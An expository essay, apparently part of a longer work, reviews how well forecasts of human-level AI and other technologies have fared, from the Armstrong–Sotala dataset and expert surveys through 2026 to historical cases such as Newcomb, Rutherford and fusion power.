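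Forecasters most often expected human-level AI in about twenty years. Of the 62 experts, 21 (34 per cent) predicted it would take 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 amateurs (39 per cent). Fifteen of the 95 forecasts had already failed, and the people who made them had expected about the same wait as everyone else. Experts also disagreed with one another about as much as amateurs did. Armstrong and colleagues later put the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 26 years for the experts and 27 for the amateurs, excluding dates after 2100.

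Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", a popular joke that AI forecasters expect human-level AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have done so by chance if the forecasts had been spread evenly across the thirty years on either side of that date, so the joke has little support. In a rougher count, published in Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and found that 31 forecasts put human-level AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 did not. When he kept only each person's earliest forecast, the figures were 19 and 27.

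### What the ninety-five can and can't show

Armstrong and Sotala had expected the forecasts to be poor. According to the psychologists they cite, experts judge best when they see similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. People who forecast human-level AI are predicting a one-time event and may not live to learn whether they were right.

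They also distinguished progress by *grind*, which takes only work and money, from progress by *insight*, which takes a new idea. Managers can often predict how long grind will take, but nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. For example, they asked how anyone would even begin to estimate when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. It was proved fourteen years later, with a good deal of help from an AI.

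The similarity between experts' and amateurs' forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. With groups this small, chance alone will often produce a gap of ten percentage points, so a real difference of that size could go undetected. Even if both groups gave the same answers on average, some individuals may have had better reasons than others.

The hump at twenty years may be partly due to Armstrong's method. He had to decide whether a phrase like "within forty years" gave a final date or a range starting immediately. If he treated it as a range, the midpoint would be twenty years away, where the hump is. He admitted making such judgement calls and published the data so that others could make their own.

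The collection also leaves out the people who said "never", so the graph makes early opinion look more optimistic than it was. None of the dated forecasts made before the 1990s put human-level AI more than fifty years away. Armstrong explains in the blog post that early sceptics mostly said it was impossible, which gave him no date to plot. By 2012, sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two".

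Armstrong thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if modern experts were unbiased and well informed, yet gave the same spread of answers as their mistaken predecessors. He concluded that both groups probably shared the same biases. This is a good reason to distrust the forecasters' methods, but it is little evidence about whether the recent dates are wrong. Someone who predicts every year that human-level AI is twenty years away will eventually be right, and a person who said so in 2010 was predicting 2030, which many well-informed people now consider reasonable.

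Muehlhauser's objection is that the forecasters were too much alike. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a later version of the collection into four categories:

| Category | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| A close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s | 18 |
| People whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
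| Others | 29 |

These numbers add up to 75, not 65. The last figure should probably be 19, because Muehlhauser also writes that the first three categories make up about 70 per cent of the total, and 46 out of 65 is 71 per cent.

With that correction, almost two-thirds of the forecasts come from one circle of friends and one series of interviews. People who read one another's emails for years tend to arrive at similar dates, so their forecasts don't count as 18 independent opinions. The search also favoured both sources, because MIRI, which paid for it, had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the futurists had co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser suspects that people with friends in machine learning would have found a rather different set. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in these forecasts, and the twenty-year hump is one of those patterns.

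AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, is less critical of predictions of human-level AI than Armstrong and Sotala are. It thinks these forecasts are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. It identifies two likely biases, both of which make the predicted dates too early. Optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published.

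### Asking researchers directly

A survey avoids the second of these biases, because it also collects the views of people who would never have published a forecast. The earliest one known dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported it with the warning that there was as yet no objective basis for such predictions. Of those who answered, 27 per cent expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take longer. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

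*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a later paper on expert opinion, makes these researchers look more doubtful than they were. It lists their answers as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 per cent, which add up to only 62. These figures are probably numbers of people. If so, the percentages are 29 (for the first three answers combined), 31 and 40, which is close to the other version.

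The median answer in the 1972 survey was fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that this is no more optimistic than the answers researchers gave four decades later. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the survey with six public statements from the same era and finds the surveyed researchers more pessimistic.

If human-level AI means doing most pen-and-paper tasks as well as a typical person, the median forecast of 2022 was only a few years too early, which would make it one of the best long-range forecasts on record. Luck played a part, because the survey offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so someone who expected thirty-five may have rounded up. The forecast was wrong if human-level AI must also handle everyday physical tasks, and Donald Michie himself might not have accepted a standard that left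 them out. He wrote in the same article that going to the Moon and back was a much easier mission for a computer than going to the tobacconist and back, since the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

Muehlhauser knows of no similar survey between 1972 and 2005. The table lists the main surveys. Its last column gives the date by which the median respondent thought human-level AI was as likely as not, or the nearest equivalent.

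| Year | Who answered | What the machine must do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | About 63 computer scientists | Show adult human intelligence | 2022 |
| 2006 | 123 people at a Dartmouth anniversary conference | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | Do research worthy of a Nobel Prize | 2045 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Reach human level | 2050 |
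| 2012–13 | 170 researchers and philosophers | Do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Beat people at every task | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Beat people at every task | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Beat people at every task | 2047 |
| 2026 | A panel of experts | Beat most professionals at desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |

Until 2023, the typical respondent in these surveys expected human-level AI to take at least 27 years, and in some surveys more than 40. It therefore seems that people who publish forecasts habitually say "about twenty years", but researchers in general do not.

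The three large surveys from 2016 to 2023 are the easiest to compare because AI Impacts used nearly identical questions each time (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The median date for human-level AI hardly changed in the first six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in the next year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. These results don't fit the claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away, because the date would then have moved a year later every year.

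### Who answers, and what they think the question is

At the 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth summer, the audience voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The audience included all the surviving participants from 1956. Fifty of the 123 voters, or 41 per cent, said never, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years. Müller, who was there, obtained the unpublished results from the organisers.

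That is a lot of "nevers" from a gathering of people interested in AI. But the voters were also asked when we would understand the organisation of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Only 15 of the 110 who answered said "never", so many who had ruled out the first achievement apparently expected the second. Perhaps they took "every other aspect" to include falling in love or being conscious. In that case they were agreeing with Geoffrey Jefferson or John Searle, and we can learn little from their answers about what machines will be able to do.

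Müller and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem in 2012 and 2013. They thought the phrase "human-level intelligence" would irritate some people and attract others, so they invented a new term and defined it as a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert still objected that nobody could know what a typical human was.

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take part in their survey, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Only seven people said the chance would never reach 50 per cent, though 28 said it would never reach 90. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians, so the medians for all respondents should be somewhat later, especially for the 90 per cent mark.

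People who were keen on AI were also more likely to reply. Of those invited from a conference on AGI, 65 per cent replied, compared with 10 per cent from the Greek association for AI. This had a limited effect on the results, because the median dates for the four groups all fell between 2040 and 2050. Even participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, where Hubert Dreyfus had been a main speaker, gave a median of 2048.

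Other answers suggest that respondents didn't base their dates on a shared or settled view of how human-level AI would be built. Around 30 people ticked a box to say that no method would ever contribute to it, far more than the seven who said it would never have an even chance of existing. When asked which approaches would contribute most, 48 per cent chose cognitive science and only 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks, the method behind today's leading systems.

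Small changes in wording can move the forecast date by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so such machines could do every occupation too, and the two dates should be close together. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people think of priests and politicians, whom we may want to be human however good the machines are. But researchers with a firm idea of when human-level AI would arrive would not have given such different dates for the same or nearly the same event.

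The latest survey in the table, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), avoids some of this vagueness by defining AGI at length. To qualify, a system had to outperform a professional who is better than 90 per cent of their colleagues. It had to do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The survey reports the views its panel held in April and May 2026. The panel included *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in past forecasting contests.

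The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

Quoting these results as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition that AGI arrives this century. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the chance under that condition reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. That point is halfway between the 2050 and 2065 marks, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions don't combine exactly. The remaining 20 per cent covers AGI after 2100, AGI never arriving, and the possibility that the panel can't agree.

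### Ray Kurzweil's report card

The dates for most of these forecasts have not passed yet. Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, is unusual because he published long lists of predictions whose dates have passed. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years in detail.

Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011, which was generous. They made 531 judgements in all. Many years later Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, this time with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, and Slashdot reported the results:

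| Judgement | For 2009 (%) | For 2019 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27 | 12 |
| Weakly true | 15 | 12 |
| Could not decide | 11 | 10 |
| Weakly false | 14 | 15 |
| False | 32 | 52 |

Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent true or weakly true was impressive for Kurzweil's ten-year predictions, since many of them were quite specific. That is hard to judge without knowing how well an ordinary engineer would have done in 1999, and the volunteers disagreed about some of the statements. Kurzweil himself judged 102 out of 108 to be correct.

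In most of his errors for 2019, he expected technology to arrive too soon. He predicted that phone calls would include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Hardly anyone has either even now. One reader suggested that he was ten years early, and another that everything takes twice as long as he thinks. Some predictions were wrong for reasons unrelated to technology. He expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019, which was false that year but true for much of 2020 because of a pandemic.

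Kurzweil was too optimistic about details such as headsets, but his best-known forecast has done better. He has long said that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, which suggests that his date was about right or even a little cautious, though a longer test with expert judges would be harder.

### Are forecasters now too slow?

Several forecasts from the past twenty years have proved too cautious. The 21 respondents to the 2009 survey were attending a conference on AGI, so they were probably more optimistic than most researchers. Their median date for a machine passing the Turing test was still 2040, about fifteen years after one did. They expected a machine to pass a nine-year-old's school exams by 2030, and language models could do that by the early 2020s.

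In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated various risks and tried to persuade one another. One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and AI specialists at 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

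An event that someone calls 2.3 per cent likely should still happen about once in 43 times, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated. But the specialists did better than people with outstanding general forecasting skill, which suggests that knowledge of the field helped. Armstrong and Sotala had found no such advantage in forecasts of human-level AI itself.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median estimate of 60 per cent for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a prize of a million dollars, and mathematicians had solved only one of them. Sarma and colleagues note that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance at about 81 per cent or higher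 and another quarter at about 30 per cent or lower.

Many of the optimists on the panel cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Pessimists mostly ignored this remark or dismissed it as company talk. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI published a solution in September 2026, about twenty months after Hassabis spoke. He was nearly right about the date, though another company solved it first. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

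In April and May 2026 the same panel forecast the length of software task that AI models would be able to finish with 80 per cent reliability, as measured by METR. Task length is the time the work would take a skilled person. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days later METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was about 18 minutes short of the median forecast, with over seven months of the year left.

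These cases don't prove that forecasters generally expect progress to be slower than it is, partly because forecasts that come true early can be scored before the rest. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can be confirmed in 2026 but can't be refuted until 2040 is over. Suppose that perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of a hundred milestones an even chance of arriving by 2040, and that fifteen might have arrived by 2026. Judged on those fifteen alone, the forecasters will look much too cautious, although half the hundred may still not have arrived by the end of 2040. The Millennium Prize forecast has this problem, but the olympiad question doesn't, because its deadline had nearly arrived when the models won.

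Forecasts for a single year are a fairer test because they can all be checked at the same time. At the start of 2025, a group of forecasters, many of them young people working in AI, predicted benchmark scores and other results for the end of that year. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their median forecast was about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. None of these three predictions was about human-level AI.

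The same forecasters, who did well on benchmarks, had a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that those who expected human-level AI soon and those who expected it much later did about equally well. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much the scores matter, so we can't use one good year of benchmark forecasts to decide whom to believe about 2030.

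Some recent forecasts greatly overestimated how fast AI would progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades dated forecasts one by one, includes Elon Musk's claim in 2025 that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He defined it as an AI smarter than any human at anything. No such system existed by early December 2026. The executives who promised driverless cars by about 2020 made the same kind of mistake.

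The errors follow a rough pattern. Forecasters have tended to expect progress later than it came in mathematics, conversation and software, where machines can learn from text or from automatic checks of their work. They have expected progress too early in headsets, cars and robots, and in machines that can do everything. Human-level AI in the full sense requires both kinds of ability, so forecasts of its arrival can't be corrected simply by moving the date earlier or later.

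### What people expect now

By late 2026 well-informed people still disagreed by decades:

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, January 2026 | A system with all human cognitive abilities | Even chance by 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that beats most professionals at desk work | 2047, if before 2100 |
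| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats most professionals at desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |

Differences in definition seem to explain little of this gap. Patel, who interviews researchers on a popular podcast, sets a higher standard than the panel, since matching the best expert in every field is harder than beating most professionals at desk work. Yet his date is twenty years earlier. Timing explains some of the gap, because the panel answered before that autumn's mathematical results. The rest seems to be disagreement about how quickly progress in mathematics and coding will spread to other work.

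Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Erdil, a researcher whom Epoch AI had cited for the view that human-level AI was decades away, was more sceptical. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

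These two forecasts are closer than their headline dates suggest. A 20 per cent chance within about two years is far from "never", and Erdil's median of 2040 is earlier than the median in almost every survey. Someone with a median of 2040 may still need to prepare for human-level AI by 2029.

Other forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project pushed their dates for AGI later during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. Forecasters ought to change their forecasts when they learn something new, and the changes should go both ways, though critics sometimes treat them as a sign that forecasters don't know what they are talking about. A date that always moves later, as Good's did in the 1960s, is more worrying.

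The expert panel changed its forecasts less. In mid-2025 its members estimated how much AI would matter to society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Nine months later, the average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most people stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

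A single date also doesn't show how unsure careful forecasters are. In January 2026 Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting very fast progress, gave superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by 2195. Lifland's corresponding dates were 2028 and 2165. Armstrong and Sotala had recommended wider ranges in 2012, but ranges this wide will be hard to prove wrong and give little help to anyone who has to choose a year to plan for.

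## How well can anyone forecast a technology decades ahead?

People who argue about when human-level AI will arrive often cite older technologies. Those who expect it soon recall the eminent scientists who dismissed aeroplanes and atomic power shortly before both appeared, while those who doubt it point to jet packs, which never became an everyday way to travel. Most of these stories are broadly true, but some have lost an important detail in retelling.

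### Newcomb and the Wright brothers

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article on flying machines on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. He doubted that anyone had found a way to land such a machine without wrecking it. An aeroplane stays up only because it moves fast, so it sinks when it slows down, and a pilot who stops, he wrote, "falls a dead mass" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). But the Wrights had already landed gliders hundreds of times, by descending to keep up their speed and slowing down just above the sand.

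Newcomb also had an argument from size, which a newspaper summarised under the title *The Prospects for Flying*. If an inventor enlarges a machine without changing its design, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only with the square. A machine twice as long has eight times the weight and four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. This is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can compensate by flying about 1.4 times as fast, and engineers can also change the design.

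Newcomb thought it proved that "no possible combination of known substances", known machines and known forces could carry people long distances by air. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled his words when Harry Atwood made that journey by air in 1911. People often quote Newcomb as having said that flight was impossible, but his claim covered only what was already known, and he expected new discoveries. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he wrote that the answer depended first on whether the necessary science would appear. His October 1903 article called it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry people between continents faster than any bird, according to Today in Science History.

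He was still wrong, because the Wrights needed only wood, cloth and a petrol engine. But he thought only that flight was impossible with existing materials and methods, not that it would always be impossible.

Wilbur Wright recalled years later that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years", and said that he had distrusted himself and avoided predictions ever since, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. The brothers had just spent a disappointing summer with a glider that produced much less lift than they had calculated. The source is weaker than the forecast's fame suggests, because Wright was remembering a gloomy remark and telling it as a joke against himself. It does show that someone can feel far from success only two years before achieving it.

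### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. *The Times* reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, explains that two of Rutherford's colleagues had recently begun splitting atoms with a beam of protons. He was right about this method, because although a proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it had brought, nearly all of them missed, so on average the experimenters lost energy.

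Newspapers quickly dropped the context. Two days after the speech, a New Zealand paper printed an agency report that experiments had proved the hopes of releasing atomic energy "to be moonshine", with no mention of protons or averages (Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933)).

Rutherford may not have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin argues that he knew neutrons might offer another way to release the energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapon it would lead to. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also mentions his fear that people would unlock this energy before they had learned to live in peace. A private fear doesn't prove that he misled the public, but it makes the speech a poor record of what he expected.

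The physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed by the moonshine remark. Later in 1933, he thought of the chain reaction while waiting at a traffic light in London, according to Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which a reader cites under *Advent calendar #23*. A nucleus repels protons because both carry a positive charge, but a neutron has no charge and can get in easily. Suppose a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases two more neutrons, and each of these splits another nucleus. The number of splits doubles each round, so after 80 rounds it reaches 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The experimenter only has to supply the first neutron, so Rutherford's calculation about beams no longer matters.

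When Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he didn't know of an element that could sustain one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium with neutrons five years later, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that in 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure probably goes back to Szilard, who recalled that Fermi had called it a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague asked what that meant, had said ten per cent. Fermi had not ruled it out, and he took the chance seriously enough to work on it. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said in 1940 that useful power from fission was fifty years away, but he says he has lost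 the source, so the remark is not reliable evidence.

### What Russell and Yudkowsky conclude

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, retells the Rutherford story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In his version, less than a day passed between Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea. He uses the story to warn against relying on people not to find the ideas that AI still lacks. Russell also argues that if astronomers found that aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing now. Yudkowsky repeats this argument, which doesn't depend on when human-level AI will arrive.

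Yudkowsky argues that when experts say a technology is fifty years away, they often mean only "I don't see how to do this", and that this feels much the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. He doesn't claim that a technology must be near whenever experts call it distant. A reader of his essay compares such forecasting to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, the player should expect to need twenty more. Just before the final roll, that forecast is wrong by nineteen, even though the player's reasoning is perfect.

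Yudkowsky gives two reasons why the feeling lasts so long. Progress depends on the people who know most, and other experts may not know what those people know. Researchers also judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have today. Yudkowsky asked how far back one would have to go for a single student today to match, in a week, anything the whole field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was about five years.

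At a conference where famous researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any. The other named Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and was confident that programs then scoring 50 or 60 per cent would not reach 80 or 90. A few months later a program scored about 70 per cent. Other programs reached about 90 per cent in 2019, so the Winograd forecast seems to have held for its two years but not for much longer.

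If experts say "fifty years" both when a technology is close and when it is far away, hearing them say it should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction. This is a good argument for being unsure about dates, but not for expecting early ones.

### Fusion power and other promises

Physicists were too pessimistic about fission but too optimistic about fusion, which joins small nuclei instead of splitting large ones. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In 1960 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke imagined huge factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. By December 2026 no commercial fusion plant was supplying electricity. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in, but the lasers had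 drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released.

In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Walsh quotes, listed such disappointments: domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars. He argued that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible.

That is true, but the items failed for different reasons. Engineers could probably build a small town under the sea if anyone wanted to pay for it and live there. The tallest building in the world is about half a mile high, and few developers have a use for one twice that height. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so a lack of demand is unlikely to stop it. Fusion is a better comparison for a sceptic, because many people want it and have worked on it for decades.

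*The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, says that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic and mentions the underwater cities that were predicted but never built. But it adds that mobile phones were more successful than some of the people who invented and promoted them had hoped.

Anyone can support either case by choosing the right examples. Suppose experts have called 200 technologies "decades away", and ten of them arrived within ten years. A writer who collects stories about sudden breakthroughs will find those ten, all of which the experts got wrong, although the experts were right about 95 per cent of the 200. To decide how far to trust an expert who says "decades" today, we need to know what share of all such forecasts turned out wrong, and neither the flight stories nor Pinker's list gives that figure.

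### What the larger studies found

A few researchers have scored whole collections of long-range forecasts instead of picking examples. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked a famous list from 1967. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked what writers of the 1990s had expected of warfare in 2020. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, requested the work and reported the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

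| Study | Forecasts | Scoring | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought very likely by 2000 | Eight technologists used a five-point scale, and a forecast needed an average in the top two grades | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements from five sources | Ten senior US Army scientists gave marks from 0 to 1 | 76% on average |
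| Arb Research | 458 predictions from nonfiction, looking at least 30 years ahead | Contractors marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous | 44%, leaving out the ambiguous ones |

These percentages don't show who forecast best, because the studies set different standards. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in a developed country had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one experimentally. In a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which they mention, only 14 per cent of forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead succeeded. That study allowed an error of up to 30 per cent of the predicted wait, early or late. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the event came between 2014 and 2026. If the technology arrived in 2010, the forecast would fail by that standard but succeed by Kott and Perconti's.

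#### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn was a nuclear strategist who became the best-known futurist of his time. The best forecasts he made with Wiener included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Their worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts for computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field.

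The study's main weakness is the vague wording of many forecasts. The judges disagreed, for example, about whether a forecast of new techniques for keeping fit had come true. Also, nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected, so we can't tell how many of the successful forecasts were obvious at the time.

Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident, whatever the exact score. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates that these innovations would come by 2000. That wording leaves unclear how likely they thought each item was, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that they also listed "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. Odds of 5 to 1 correspond to a chance of 83 per cent, so they must have given the hundred on the main list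 an even better chance than that, yet fewer than half of those came true.

#### Weapons of 2020

The sources for the military study included think-tank reports, a magazine article and a novel. Kott and Perconti also found that forecasts about information did better than forecasts about physical things. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems together scored 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Albright explains the similar gap in the 1967 list by saying that computing was already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful, so forecasters could extend an existing trend. Extending that trend helps more with predicting computing power than with predicting what people will be able to make computers do.

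The average of 0.76 probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy. Many writers had said only that something was possible if research went well, but Kott and Perconti rewrote this as a plain statement that it would be available. This makes the forecasters look bolder than they were and the score hard to interpret. Some forecasts also contradict each other. One writer expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on the ground or in the air, so at least one of them was wrong. The Army scientists scored the forecasts by July 2018, before the forecasts were due. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, still put the accuracy at 76 per cent or better, depending on the definition.

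Military planners have usually been less accurate about the near future. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes their optimism partly to wishful thinking and partly to programme managers who exaggerate to win funding. It finds that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term.

#### Three science fiction writers

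Karnofsky chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because they were famous for their stories, not for correct predictions. The table gives the share of predictions that were correct, with the number of clear cases in brackets. "Difficult" predictions are those the scorers thought went well beyond the trends of the time or were unusually detailed.

| Writer | All | Technology only | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
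| Asimov | 44% (52) | 73% (15) | 48% (21) |
| Clarke | 47% (277) | 51% (167) | 58% (24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (60) | 41% (34) | 6% (17) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly wrote that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein predicted that we would have conquered the common cold, and also that we would still be looking for a cure.

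Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as a thoughtful person might. He also believes that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he has a reason to want long-range forecasting to work. There is no agreed standard for good accuracy. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb Research filled in a typical waiting time for each writer. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the difficult predictions than they did overall, which suggests that the difficulty ratings were rough or the samples too small.

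Other futurists have done much worse. Dan Luu, who scored a different group, rated the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions 3 per cent accurate and found those of John Naisbitt, a popular writer on social trends, too vague to score.

#### Why these studies settle so little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found no study good enough to answer this question, and a follow-up he commissioned didn't answer it either. He gives no overall accuracy figure because he thinks the old forecasts can't support one.

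Some old forecasts are easy to check. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check, because it's unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that does well only on intelligence tests. Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, so nobody can check their calibration. They had little reason to be careful, since hardly anyone planned to check the results.

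People sometimes cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock as showing that experts can't forecast more than five years ahead. Muehlhauser points out that Tetlock's 2005 results included only a few forecasts as long as ten years, and that accuracy had fallen less by the five-year mark than he had assumed.

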